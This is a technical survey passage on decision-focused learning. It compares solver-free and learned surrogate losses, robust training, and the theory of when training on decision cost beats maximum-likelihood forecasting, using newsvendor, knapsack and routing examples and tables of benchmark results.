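Several recent papers try to avoid the repeated solver calls that SPO+ and most of its rivals need. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, build their loss on the two scaling properties of the decision loss. They train the model to forecast only the direction of the cost vector, because rescaling a forecast doesn't change the action, and give more weight to cases with large costs:

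loss = ‖c‖ × ‖ĉ − c/‖c‖‖².

For true times of 1 and 0.8 hours, the target is (0.78, 0.62) and the weight is 1.28. If both times double, the target stays the same and the weight doubles. With unlimited data, the best forecast is the mean of c divided by the mean of ‖c‖. This forecast has the same direction as the mean of c, so it leads to the best action. The loss is therefore consistent without any symmetry condition, and it leads to the right choice in the skewed motorway example.

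On the 5 × 5 grid, the method trained 4 to 100 times faster than the other decision-focused methods. Its decisions were better when the linear model was correct and competitive when the model was badly wrong. On a knapsack problem with 16 items, it did clearly better than the others when there were few training cases.

This loss doesn't include the set of allowed actions, so a road that no sensible route would use counts as much as a busy junction. In that respect it is closer to a designed penalty and resembles the normalization step of Schutte, Berden and colleagues. Wan and Liu's limits on the decision loss for finite data also assume that the model family contains the ideal forecast.

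*Scaling Decision-Focused Learning to Large Problems with Lagrangian Decomposition* (Eilles-Chan Way, Percot and colleagues, 2026) keeps the solver but gives it easier problems. For a knapsack with ten capacity limits, the method makes ten copies of the item selection, one for each limit. It penalizes disagreement between the copies, using weights called Lagrange multipliers, instead of requiring them to agree. If we fix these weights beforehand, only one copy depends on the forecasts, so training only has to solve a knapsack with one limit. The table gives the decision loss as a percentage of the best possible value.

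| Training method | 100 items | 200 items | 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 7.8 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| SPO+ | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| SPO+ on one single-limit problem | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SPO+ switching among all ten | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

SPO+ took between 1,904 and 4,692 seconds to reach its best model on the full problem, and between 41 and 107 seconds in the version with one single-limit problem. These times don't seem to include finding the prices, which took 4,218 seconds on one process and 462 on ten for 200 items and all ten copies. When every method had the same total time, including the time to find the prices, the decomposition still gave better decisions on the largest knapsacks. But on a portfolio problem with 200 assets, combining the decomposition with SPO+ raised the decision loss from 2.1 to 14.8 percent.

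Other methods save time by calling the solver less often or not at all. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) solves the full problem only occasionally and uses the constraints' dual values from the latest solution to adjust the training targets until the next one. It proves a bound on the decision loss for problems that split into groups with one choice each, assuming the linear version of the problem has a unique whole-number solution. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) replaces the solver with neural layers that choose links in a network, and it learns without examples of optimal choices. *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (Signorelli and Lombardi, 2025) estimates many of the decision costs with a learned loss instead of calling the solver.

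### Learning from noisy days

A model trained on decision cost can also overfit to chance outcomes in its training data. Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith illustrate this with a coffee stand whose owner turns each day's chocolate into ice cream, cookies or hot chocolate. Suppose that on mild days cookies always earn 50, and either ice cream or hot chocolate, with equal probability, earns 60 while the other earns 20. Cookies are the best choice because the other two average 40, but in hindsight one of the others always earned more. A flexible model could reach zero decision loss on past days by picking each day's winner, and it would never recommend cookies.

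More data would reveal the mistake, but Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith argue that some of the imbalance would remain. An option with highly variable costs is more often the best in hindsight, so training adjusts its forecast more often. The forecasts for steadier options can then stay poor, even though those options may be the safer choices.

They propose three more robust losses. One replaces each day's results with the average over similar days, which in the example gives 40, 40 and 50, making cookies the target. Another uses robust optimization to look for a decision that stays good if the estimated averages are somewhat wrong. The robust losses generally improved decisions on new data across three problems and two training methods, without more computation per pass. The averaging version brings back some conventional prediction, because it estimates the mean before judging decisions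 against it.

Training on these losses still minimizes their average. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* instead minimizes the conditional value at risk of the decision loss, which is the average loss across the worst 5 percent of cases, or another chosen share.

### Using the prediction loss as a guide

Even when the gradient of the decision loss exists, it may be too small to be useful. Jeon and colleagues measured the gradients of the prediction loss and the decision loss while training a model to divide an advertising budget among websites. The prediction gradient was often about 100 times as large as the decision gradient, and the two usually pointed in conflicting directions. Simply adding the losses, as Elmachtoub and Grigas had suggested for their two-route example, would therefore let the prediction loss dominate.

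Jeon and colleagues first scale both gradients to length 1, which gives the directions u_pred and u_dec. The model then moves against

α × u_pred + u_dec,

rescaled to the geometric mean of the two original lengths. If those lengths are 100 and 1, the combined gradient has length 10. With α = 1, it points exactly halfway between the two directions, so a small enough step doesn't make either loss worse. In a second version, α falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around the fiftieth pass through the data, so that accuracy guides only the early training.

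The table gives the decision loss, averaged over ten runs, on a scale from 0 (perfect decisions) to 1 (a very bad reference decision). The second budget problem adds 500 random click rates that the model must also forecast.

| Training method | Knapsack, equal weights | Knapsack, varied weights | Budget | Budget with extra targets | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 0.258 | 0.360 | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.515 |
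| Decision loss | 0.190 | 0.330 | 0.163 | 0.387 | 0.517 |
| Equal mix of the losses | 0.065 | 0.219 | 0.380 | 0.533 | 0.512 |
| Best of five fixed mixes | 0.063 | 0.219 | 0.168 | 0.338 | 0.509 |
| Guided, constant α | 0.066 | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.278 | 0.504 |
| Guided, falling α | 0.068 | 0.204 | 0.100 | 0.288 | 0.504 |

On the budget problems, an equal mix was only slightly better than the prediction loss alone, as the difference in gradient size suggests. The guided versions did best there, although results varied so much between runs that some of the gaps may be due to chance. On the knapsack with equal weights, almost any mixture worked far better than either loss alone. Reducing α made hardly any difference, so these results don't show that accuracy helps only at the start. The method also needs exact gradients of the decision loss. Jeon and colleagues leave combining it with surrogates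 such as SPO+ to future work.

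## The case for learning the loss instead of designing it

Training on decision cost still requires someone to derive a surrogate or a smoothed problem for each new kind of decision. In *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead measure how decisions respond to forecast errors and fit a loss to the measurements. Their method requires a solver and a way to calculate costs, but nobody has to work out why some errors harm decisions more than others.

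### Fitting a loss to sampled errors

They fit a separate *locally optimized decision loss* to each past case, in four steps:

1. Add random noise to the true outcome to produce K wrong forecasts.
2. Solve the decision problem for each wrong forecast.
3. Work out the decision loss of each resulting action.
4. Fit a simple function of the forecast error to those K losses by least squares.

The forecaster then trains on the fitted functions without calling the solver again. Shah and colleagues chose convex functions that equal zero for a correct forecast, so that gradient descent has a slope to follow even where the true decision loss is flat. In the table, eₗ is the error in the forecast of quantity l, and the method fits the weights w and h.

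| Family | Function | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted squares | sum of wₗ × eₗ² | Some forecasts matter more than others |
| Directed weighted squares | The same, with separate weights for over- and underestimates | Direction matters too |
| Quadratic | sum of hₗₘ × eₗ × eₘ over all pairs | Two errors can offset or reinforce each other |
| Directed quadratic | The same, with separate weights for each combination of signs | Both direction and interaction |

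Each case has its own weights, so overestimating an item can be costly on one day and harmless on the next. The quadratic family also helps the buyer who picks one of two items worth 10 and 9, whose decision losses no pair of separate penalties could reproduce. Least-squares fits to the same four forecasts give:

| Forecasts for A and B | Decision loss | Weighted squares | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
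| 10, 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13, 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 10, 12 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 13, 12 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The fitted quadratic is 0.099 × (e_B − e_A/2)², so overrating A partly cancels the charge for overrating B.

### Tests against hand-crafted surrogates

The first of three test problems is to pick the most valuable of 50 items. An item's value is 10x³ − 6.5x, where x is a feature between −1 and 1, but the forecasting model has to be a straight line. The least-squares line slopes slightly downwards, so the item with the lowest x gets the highest forecast and is chosen, though it is usually the worst one. With any upward-sloping line, the chosen item is usually the best one. The second problem is to advertise on two of five websites so that as many as possible of ten users click at least once. The third is to divide money among 50 shares, weighing return against risk.

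In the table of results, 0 is the quality of decisions from random forecasts and 1 is the quality from perfect ones.

| Training loss | Items | Advertising | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −0.95 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Decision cost, trained through the optimization step | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Learned weighted squares | −0.93 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Learned directed weighted squares | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
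| Learned quadratic | −0.75 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Learned directed quadratic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Learned neural network | 0.96 | 0.81 | −0.11 |

On the first two problems, training through the optimization step relied on surrogates that experts had designed, and the directed quadratic loss beat both surrogates. The learned loss came second on the portfolio problem, which needs no surrogate because its exact gradients are informative.

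The right loss family depended on the problem. The direction of errors mattered for picking items, since overrating the best item does no harm. Interactions between errors mattered in advertising, where the total clicks on each website count most and the errors for one website tend to be in the same direction. The neural network could take any shape, including non-convex ones, and on the portfolio problem it did worse than random forecasts. A person still has to choose a family, but trying all four takes little extra computation because they can use the same solved samples.

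Producing the samples takes a lot of computation. The advertising result required solving each case for 5,000 wrong forecasts, whereas training directly on decision quality for 500 steps would solve each case 500 times. The directed quadratic loss scored 0.85 with 500 samples and 0.59 with 50. But many processors can share the sampling, and with more than 20 cores, learning the loss took less time than training through the surrogate. Training five to ten forecasters on the same fitted losses takes little more computation per forecaster than ordinary training.

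### Sampling the errors that models make

Shah and colleagues also checked whether a loss that fits better leads to better decisions. In the advertising problem, all five kinds of learned loss fitted the random-noise forecasts about equally well, with average errors of 0.009 to 0.011, yet decision quality ranged from 0.50 to 0.92. But when they measured the fit on forecasts from the models trained with each loss, decision quality fell almost linearly as the error rose. The quadratic loss had an average error of 0.009 and the best decisions, while directed weighted squares had an error of 0.056 and the worst. However, there are only five points, and the causation may partly run the other way, because a model that decides well mostly makes harmless forecasting errors, which a loss can match easily.

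Adding random noise to the true values is a poor way to generate sample forecasts when the forecaster can't get close to the truth. *Leaving the Nest* (Shah, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a harder version of the item problem, where an item's value is 10x³ − 7.5x. The curve has equal peaks at x = −0.5 and x = 1, but it is flatter around −0.5, so the best item is usually there. The noisy forecasts usually have their highest point near −0.5 too. The forecaster, however, can only fit a straight line, which always has its highest point at one end, so it can't make the errors in these samples.

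Their *efficient global losses* change the sampling and fitting steps. The sampling step now trains up to ten ordinary models on squared error and saves their forecasts at intervals during training. In the fitting step, a neural network computes the weights from the features of each forecast, so all the cases help determine them. The table gives decision quality on the same scale as before, although the portfolio problem now gives less importance to risk.

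| Training loss | Harder items | Items | Advertising | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −0.65 | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Best hand-crafted surrogate or exact gradient | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.141 |
| Lawless and Zhou's case weights | −0.68 | −0.96 | 0.65 | 0.133 |
| Local losses, 32 samples per case | −0.68 | −0.38 | 0.84 | 0.146 |
| Local losses, 2,048 samples per case | −0.67 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.154 |
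| Global losses, 32 samples per case | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.153 |

The best score a straight line can reach on the harder problem is 0.69. On the advertising problem, the new method took 647 seconds to learn weighted squares, 94 percent less than the old method's 10,430 seconds. The difference is smaller when the decision problem is quick to solve.

Because the table shows the best family for each problem as judged by test results, it slightly overstates how well the learned losses perform. On the portfolio problem, the global loss that did best on validation data scored 0.145 on the test. Neither change helped the directed quadratic loss on this problem, and Shah and colleagues attribute that to a market shift between the validation and test periods.

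### Consistency

Sharing the weights also removes a flaw of the local losses. Suppose item A is worth 1 on 85 percent of days and 0 on the rest, no feature distinguishes the days, and item B is always worth 0.8. A is the better choice because its mean is 0.85. On A's bad days, choosing it loses 0.8, while on its good days, choosing B loses only 0.2. If the sampled forecasts for A are spread evenly up to 1 on either side of its true value, the fitted weighted squares have a weight of 0.325 on bad days and 0.165 on good ones. The forecast with the lowest average loss is then

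(0.85 × 0.165 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.325 × 0) / (0.85 × 0.165 + 0.15 × 0.325) = 0.74,

and the buyer takes B. When the weights depend only on features, all these days have the same weight, it cancels out, and the forecast is 0.85.

Shah and colleagues prove that weighted squares with shared weights are consistent for linear costs. Their numerical example of the flaw seems to contain an error, because refitting the weights to the samples they list leads to the right choice. The proof does not cover the directed families, where shared weights lead to an expectile instead of the mean, and the expectile can still favour the wrong item.

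### Learning the weights from the finished forecaster

*TaskMet* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also uses a quadratic loss with weights from a neural network, but doesn't fit it to sampled decision losses. The method trains the forecaster on the current weights, calculates how a small change in the weights would change the trained forecaster and therefore the decision loss, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The paper calls the weights a *metric* because they define a distance between forecast and outcome.

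The decision cost affects the forecaster only through these weights, so the forecaster is still trained to predict the real outcomes, which kept its forecasts fairly accurate. On the advertising problem, its squared error was about twice that of ordinary squared-error training, compared with 8 times for the local quadratic loss and 17 times for training on decision cost alone. Decision quality was 0.83 for the learned metric, 0.84 for the local loss, 0.91 for decision cost alone and 0.54 for squared-error training. On the portfolio problem, the learned metric and squared-error training both scored 0.33, while the local loss scored 0.17.

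The weights can also be informative in themselves. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart that included irrelevant measurements, the pole's angle received the highest weight. But the method needs a gradient of the decision cost, so for discrete choices someone still has to supply a smoothed version of the problem. Bansal and colleagues also warn that bad gradients can make the metric collapse, after which the forecasts may not recover.

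### Refitting the loss during training

Another way to get realistic errors is to keep updating the loss as the forecaster trains. Zharmagambetov, Amos and colleagues (2023) do this in *Landscape Surrogate* with a method called LANCER. Each round runs the current forecaster on every training case, solves for the actions and records their costs. It then refits a neural network to all the costs so far and trains the forecaster with that network as the loss. Their forecasting tests used eight to ten rounds, so they had to call the solver about eight to ten times per case. On a portfolio problem where random forecasts score 1 and perfect ones 0, LANCER scored 0.53, against 0.57 for squared error, 0.55 for local losses and 0.52 for exact gradients. They list having to tune the network as a drawback.

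*Locally Convex Global Loss Network for Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2024) removes the choice of family by using one network that is always convex in the forecast. One of its tests is a stocking problem, much like the newspaper seller's, in which the forecaster gives a probability to each of five levels of demand. Perfect decisions score 0 and ordering nothing scores 1. The new network scored 0.174 and LANCER 0.182, while ordinary forecasting, which trains for accurate probabilities, scored 0.242. The local loss scored 0.378 and the two global losses about 0.37, so both earlier methods did worse than ordinary forecasting. The local loss had only 32 samples per case, far fewer than in its original tests.

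Signorelli and Lombardi compared most of these methods on problems where the planner may have to repair a decision afterwards, at a penalty. Their own method fits a Gaussian process, a flexible curve with an uncertainty estimate, to each case. When the uncertainty is too high, training calls the real solver and adds the result to the data. The table gives decision losses, with ranges covering the four families of function.

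| Training method | Knapsack, unknown weights | Knapsack, unknown values | Knapsack, unknown capacity | Covering problem | Solver calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 1.78 | 129 | 7.8 | 3.06 | 0 |
| Local losses | 1.76–5.85 | 128–813 | 7.8–17.4 | 0.75–5.18 | 250 |
| Global losses | 1.34–1.97 | 125–276 | 3.6–6.4 | 1.36–2.43 | 32–42 |
| LANCER | 4.85 | 545 | 7.2 | 3.87 | 31–43 |
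| Gaussian processes | 1.04 | 75 | 3.5 | 1.18 | 30–42 |
| Random noise added to forecasts | 1.40 | 35 | 4.3 | 1.05 | 143–359 |
| SPO+ | – | 14 | – | – | 85 |

Locally fitted directed weighted squares were the best method on the covering problem but more than three times as bad as ordinary training on the knapsack problem with unknown weights. Choosing a loss family without checking its decisions on validation data is therefore a large risk. For the rival methods, Signorelli and Lombardi used the inventors' recommended settings, which may not suit these problems.

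SPO+ did far better than the other methods on the one problem it applies to. Learned losses are therefore most useful for problems where nobody has derived a suitable surrogate or gradient, such as those with uncertain constraints.

### Errors in the fitted loss and in the costs

A forecaster trained on a learned loss moves towards forecasts where that loss is low, even if it is low by mistake. Liu warns that errors in the learned loss feed back into training this way, so a guarantee must cover both the optimization and the statistical error of the fit. The Gaussian processes offer some protection because they can flag forecasts far from any sample. But on the knapsack with unknown values, they led to twice the decision loss of the noise-based method, which always uses the real solver.

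Uncertain constraints can also reintroduce hand-set weights. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* freezes its neural replacement for the solver, then trains the forecaster with a loss that penalizes each constraint a selection violates under the real outcomes. Each type of constraint has its own weight in the loss.

None of these methods can correct a wrong cost formula, and the mistake is harder to spot in thousands of fitted weights than in a single penalty. But the optimization step can be wrong as long as the measured costs are right. Signorelli and Lombardi use one cost function to choose the action and another to score it. Similarly, a delivery company could plan with fixed travel times, score the routes in a simulator that includes delays, and let training shift the forecasts to compensate for the delays the planner ignores. If fuel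 prices or penalties later change, the company has to repeat the sampling and the training.

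## How wrong must the model be before decision-based training pays?

Many of the largest gains from training on decision cost came from tests that fit a straight line to a curve. If the model family contains the true process, the choice between training on decision cost and training on forecast accuracy depends on which needs less data.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of fitting the same family of distributions. Let θ be the family's parameters and w(θ) the action with the lowest expected cost if θ is correct.

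- **Maximum likelihood** picks the θ that gives the past outcomes the highest probability, and then takes the action w(θ).
- **Decision-cost fitting** picks the θ whose action w(θ) would have cost least, on average, over the past outcomes, and then takes that action.

They also included sample average approximation, which uses no family at all.

### A badly wrong family

Suppose the newspaper seller assumes that demand follows an exponential distribution, although it really follows a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. An exponential distribution has one parameter, its mean m, and its 0.8 quantile is m × ln 5 ≈ 1.609m. It describes this seller's demand poorly because it makes demand near zero the most likely.

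With plenty of records, maximum likelihood sets m to the average demand, 100. The seller then orders 160.9 papers at an expected cost of 61.0, which is worse than the 39.9 from ordering the mean. Decision-cost fitting sets m to 72.6, so the seller orders 1.609 × 72.6 = 116.8 papers, the best order. This gives the lowest possible expected cost, 28.0, although the fitted mean is 27 papers too low.

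If a shortage and a surplus later both cost 1, the seller needs the median, which is 0.693m in the exponential family:

| Basis for the order | Mean | Order at 4 to 1 | Expected cost | Order at 1 to 1 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 100 | 160.9 | 61.0 | 69.3 | 31.8 |
| Decision-cost fitting at 4 to 1 | 72.6 | 116.8 | 28.0 | 50.3 | 49.8 |
| True distribution | 100 | 116.8 | 28.0 | 100 | 16.0 |

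Unless the seller refits it, the model that was perfect for the old costs is now much the worse of the two.

### When the family is right

The 2023 paper proves that if the family contains the true distribution, maximum likelihood has the lowest regret in large samples, followed by decision-cost fitting and then sample average approximation, although two of them can tie. Regret here means the expected cost above the lowest anyone could reach without hindsight. Each method's regret shrinks like 1/n for n records, so the methods differ only in the number that multiplies 1/n. That number varies with the sample, but the ranking holds for its whole distribution, so for any threshold, the number for maximum likelihood is the least likely to exceed it.

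The proof uses the fact that the cost curve is almost flat near the best action, so the regret there is roughly half the curve's curvature times the squared error in the action. The method with the least variable estimates therefore has the lowest regret. By the Cramér–Rao bound, that method is maximum likelihood.

Suppose the seller correctly assumes a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 and has to estimate only its mean. With maximum likelihood, the seller orders the average of past demand plus 16.8. With decision-cost fitting, the seller can shift the assumed mean until the order equals the 0.8 quantile of past demand, which is also the order under sample average approximation. With 100 records, the maximum-likelihood order has a standard error of 2.0 papers and the quantile order 2.9. The curvature of the expected cost is 0.07, so the average regrets are about 0.14 and 0.29 a day.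 The quantile order varies more because it depends mainly on how many days lie on each side of the quantile, while the average uses every past day's exact demand.

If the family is wrong, the ranking reverses. As the records accumulate, maximum likelihood settles on the member of the family closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Decision-cost fitting settles on the member that leads to the action with the lowest expected cost, so its limiting cost can't be higher than that of maximum likelihood. The regret of sample average approximation goes to zero. In the exponential example, the limiting regrets are 33.0 for maximum likelihood and zero for the other two methods.

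The comparison between the two fitting methods also holds for problems with known constraints and for decisions that depend on features. Sample average approximation doesn't extend directly to decisions with features, though. If no two days have exactly the same weather, a rule can match the best action for each past day and still give no useful action for tomorrow.

Elmachtoub and colleagues tested the theory on a newsvendor problem with five products, in which a shortage cost 5 and a surplus cost 1. A single parameter determined the mean demand for all five, so decision-cost fitting couldn't correct each order separately. With only 10 to 50 records, the methods ranked as the theorems predict, both when the assumed standard deviations were right and when they were wrong. As the assumed values moved gradually away from the true ones, the ranking gradually reversed.

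### Nearly right models

The theorems don't describe that gradual change. They rank maximum likelihood first for a perfect family and last for one with the slightest relevant error, given unlimited data. Since real models are always a little wrong, this says little about what to do with a few hundred records. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, therefore split the regret into parts that shrink at different speeds:

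regret = limiting regret + (a term that shrinks like 1/√n) + (a term that shrinks like 1/n).

Decision-cost fitting is never worse on the first two parts, which the paper calls a "universal double benefit". Its limiting regret is no higher, and its 1/√n term is zero because its estimates approach the lowest point the family can reach on the cost curve, where small errors hardly matter. Maximum likelihood can end up on a slope of the curve, where small errors change the cost more. At an order of 160.9, each extra newspaper costs the seller about 1, so chance variation in the records affects the regret. With 100 records, the exponential model fitted by maximum likelihood has a regret of 33.0, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Decision-cost fitting has an average regret of 0.29.

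Maximum likelihood can still have the smaller 1/n term if the model is nearly right. The paper measures the model's error by δ, the difference between the two methods' limiting regrets, and by a bound on how much the curvature and variability of the two fitting criteria differ between the true distribution and the fitted one. When both are small, maximum likelihood is less likely than decision-cost fitting to produce a very large regret, up to an approximation error that vanishes with more data. Decision-cost fitting is more likely to avoid regrets between the two limits, and there is no general ranking for moderately larger regrets.

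The seller's problem shows roughly how large an error must be to matter. Suppose the seller assumes a bell curve, estimates only its mean, and may have the wrong standard deviation. Decision-cost fitting compensates by shifting the mean, but maximum likelihood does not. The table gives the approximate average regret per day when the true standard deviation is 20.

| Records | Likelihood, assuming 20 | Likelihood, assuming 22 | Likelihood, assuming 25 | Decision-cost fitting, any of these |
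|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

With 25 records, the two methods perform equally well when the assumed standard deviation is off by about 5 papers. That error falls to about 2.4 papers with 100 records and 0.8 with 1,000. So a model that is good enough for a new shop can be too crude for the same shop three years later, with more records, even if demand hasn't changed.

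*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) derives this pattern for smooth nonlinear costs without features. The analysis assumes that the model's error shrinks like 1/n^α, so that it can be compared with the sampling noise, which shrinks like 1/√n. Maximum likelihood is best when α is above 1/2, because the model error becomes negligible, and sample average approximation is best when α is below 1/2, because the model error dominates. Decision-cost fitting ranks between them in both cases.

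At exactly 1/2, the two kinds of error are comparable in size. Maximum likelihood has the least variance and the most bias, while sample average approximation has the most variance and the least bias. Any of the three methods can have the lowest regret. Lan and colleagues consider this the most relevant case in practice.

The direction of the model's error matters as well as its size. Suppose the bell curve is right except on very quiet days, when demand is more scattered than it predicts but has the same average. The overall mean and the 0.8 quantile don't change, so maximum likelihood still leads to the right order however much data the seller collects. A standard test of fit might reject this model anyway. Lan and colleagues give a general condition for such harmless errors.

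### Faster learning with linear costs

These results assume that the expected cost curves smoothly around a single best action. In routing and other linear problems, the best action jumps from one corner of the feasible set to another, and accurate forecasting can have a greater advantage. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, compared least-squares forecasting with choosing the model whose decisions would have had the lowest cost on past data.

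In their simplest example, a feature x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. One action costs Y and the other costs −Y, where Y is x plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model takes the mean of Y to be x − θ, where θ is estimated from data and its true value is zero. Using a nonzero θ leads to the wrong action when x lies between 0 and θ, and the average regret is θ²/2. The least-squares estimate of θ from n observations has variance 1/n, so its average regret is 1/(2n).

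Fitting to decision cost improves more slowly with added data than least squares does. Every θ between two neighbouring values of x in the data leads to the same past decisions, so all of them have the same decision cost on that data. In simulations with 32 to 2,048 records, the regret from fitting to decision cost fell roughly like 1/n^(2/3), so halving it takes about 2.8 times as many records, compared with twice as many for least squares.

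In general, the speed depends on how often the decision is a close call. Let Δ be the gap in expected cost between the best action and the next best corner. Hu and colleagues assume that the probability that Δ is between 0 and t is at most proportional to t^α. (This α is unrelated to the one Lan and colleagues use.) If close calls are rare, α is large. In the simple example, α is 1.

A forecaster with a typical error of 1/√n mostly chooses wrongly when the gap is smaller than about 1/√n. That happens in a share of cases proportional to (1/√n)^α, and each mistake costs about 1/√n at most. Multiplying the two gives a regret that shrinks like 1/n^((1+α)/2). For decision-cost fitting, the paper proves a rate of 1/n^((1+α)/(2+α)), ignoring logarithmic factors:

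| α | Least squares | Decision-cost fitting | Records needed to halve the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no limit on close calls) | 1/n^(1/2) | 1/n^(1/2) | 4 times as many for both |
| 1 | 1/n | 1/n^(2/3) | 2 and 2.8 times as many |
| 2 | 1/n^(3/2) | 1/n^(3/4) | 1.6 and 2.5 times as many |

Hu and colleagues also prove that no method that assumes only that the set of possible decision rules is correct can beat the slower rate in every case. Least squares is faster because it also assumes that the forecasting model is correct. Liu attributes the difference to lost information, since turning forecasts into decisions discards much of what the data contain. This loss helps when the model is wrong, because fitting then focuses on the errors that affect decisions, but it slows learning when the model is correct.

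The faster rate disappears if the family of forecasting models is wrong. Decision-based training still approaches the best decisions that family can produce, while least squares may not.

### Do flexible models settle the matter?

Flexible models such as random forests and neural networks should reduce the need for decision-based training. Hu and colleagues tested this on the usual 5 × 5 grid of roads, with five features and true costs that followed a degree-5 polynomial. Minimizing the decision cost exactly was too slow, so they used SPO+ instead. They trained three kinds of model on 50 to 1,000 records.

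When the model included the right polynomial terms, least squares did better than SPO+. When the model was linear in the raw features, and therefore wrong, SPO+ did better, though its decisions could still be poor. A kernel model, which can approximate almost any smooth curve, did only slightly worse than the correct polynomial when trained with least squares, and its regret approached zero as the data grew. The same kernel model did worse when trained with SPO+. In this test, replacing the linear model helped more than changing its loss.

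The comparison doesn't rule out a better decision-based method. SPO+ is only a substitute for the decision cost, and Hu and colleagues had to use an approximate method to train the SPO+ kernel model on more than 500 records.

Flexible models also need more data. For one flexible forecaster, Hu and colleagues prove a regret of 1/n^(β(1+α)/(2β+p)), where n is the number of records, p is the number of features and β is roughly the number of derivatives the true relationship has. With α = 1 and β = 2, halving the regret takes about 4.8 times as many records if there are 5 features, and 64 times as many if there are 20. A company with twenty features and a few hundred records may therefore have to use a simple model, even though it is wrong. Elmachtoub and colleagues (2023) similarly caution that a correct model may need so many parameters that a small, wrong one leads to better decisions. Some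 organisations also want a model that people can read, such as a shallow decision tree, and these models are usually misspecified.

With nonlinear costs, a flexible model of the mean isn't enough. A neural network that forecasts mean demand perfectly but assumes an exponential distribution around it would still lead the seller to order 160.9 papers. The 2023 theorem also doesn't apply directly to large networks, because it assumes that a single parameter setting is best. At least without features, this means the model can't have more parameters than the decision has variables.

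*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) finds that how wrong the model is still matters when planners choose robust actions to protect against uncertain costs. It compares training on the cost of those robust actions with ordinary SPO+ training followed by the same kind of robust planning. All the forecasters were linear, while the true costs in a transportation problem followed polynomials of degree 1 to 4. The two methods did about equally well with 50 decision variables and linear costs. Training on the robust actions had a clearer advantage with more variables and curved costs, even though its forecasts were less accurate.

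### Finding out which case applies

A planner can fit the model both ways without knowing the true distribution and compare the average costs of the resulting decisions on held-out records. The difference estimates the part of the model's error that matters. For the exponential model, the costs of the two orders differ by an average of 33 a day, with a standard deviation of about 31. After 25 days, the standard error of the average difference is about 6, so the seller can already tell that the likelihood fit is much worse.

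Small errors are much harder to detect. If the seller assumes a standard deviation of 22, the likelihood order is about 118.5 papers instead of 116.8 and costs only 0.1 more a day. A difference that small would take more than 4,000 days to confirm. When a long comparison shows no clear winner, little money depends on the choice, and maximum likelihood has the advantage of a forecast that can be used for other decisions.

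A seller can also check the quantile that the decision uses. Under the likelihood-fitted exponential model, 160.9 papers should meet demand on 80 percent of days, but they actually meet it on 99.9 percent. A few weeks of records would reveal the problem without a second model. The decision-fitted version passes this test because its order quantity meets demand on exactly 80 percent of days. However, its median is 50.3 papers, and demand is below that on fewer than 1 percent of days, so a seller who expects prices to change should check several quantiles.

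For linear problems, the planner can count how often the forecast costs of the two best actions differ by less than a typical forecast error. If this is rare, a planner with an accurate model will seldom choose the wrong action. However, the count depends on the forecasts, so a badly wrong model can make two actions with similar true costs appear far apart.

The planner can also train the simple model on a quarter of the records, then half, then all of them. If the decision cost stops falling, the simple model may have reached its limit, or no model may be able to do better. Training a more flexible model on the same records can distinguish these explanations. If its decision cost keeps falling as records are added and drops below the simple model's, the simple model family is wrong in a way that costs money, and the planner can either switch to the flexible model or fit the simple one to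 decision cost.

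## Do the gains hold up in benchmarks, contests and field trials?

A planner with good records can test each method on the decision at hand, but one who has to choose before having those records must rely on published comparisons. Most of these come from the inventors of one of the methods being compared. Many also use simulated data, so the experimenter decides how misspecified the models are.

### Benchmark problems

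For years, researchers tested decision-focused methods on different datasets, which made some comparisons inconsistent. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues tried to fix this by running several methods on one set of problems with public data in *Decision-Focused Learning: Foundations, State of the Art, Benchmark and Future Opportunities* (2023). All the problems came from earlier papers on decision-focused learning, so the results are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how often an ordinary company has a problem that needs them. Plain forecasting has also beaten decision-focused methods in some tests, such as Hu and colleagues' road grid test when the model included the right polynomial terms.

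*Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe, 2018) compared neural networks trained for accuracy with networks trained on decision quality, using a simpler and a more complex network for each. The tasks were dividing an advertising budget, matching pairs and recommending a varied set of items. The accuracy-trained networks were significantly more accurate in almost every case but led to worse decisions. On the budget problem, the two decision-focused networks had the largest squared errors and led to the best decisions. On the recommendation problem, the simpler decision-focused network did best. The complex network trained for accuracy was 23 percent behind it, and the simpler one trained for accuracy did extremely poorly.

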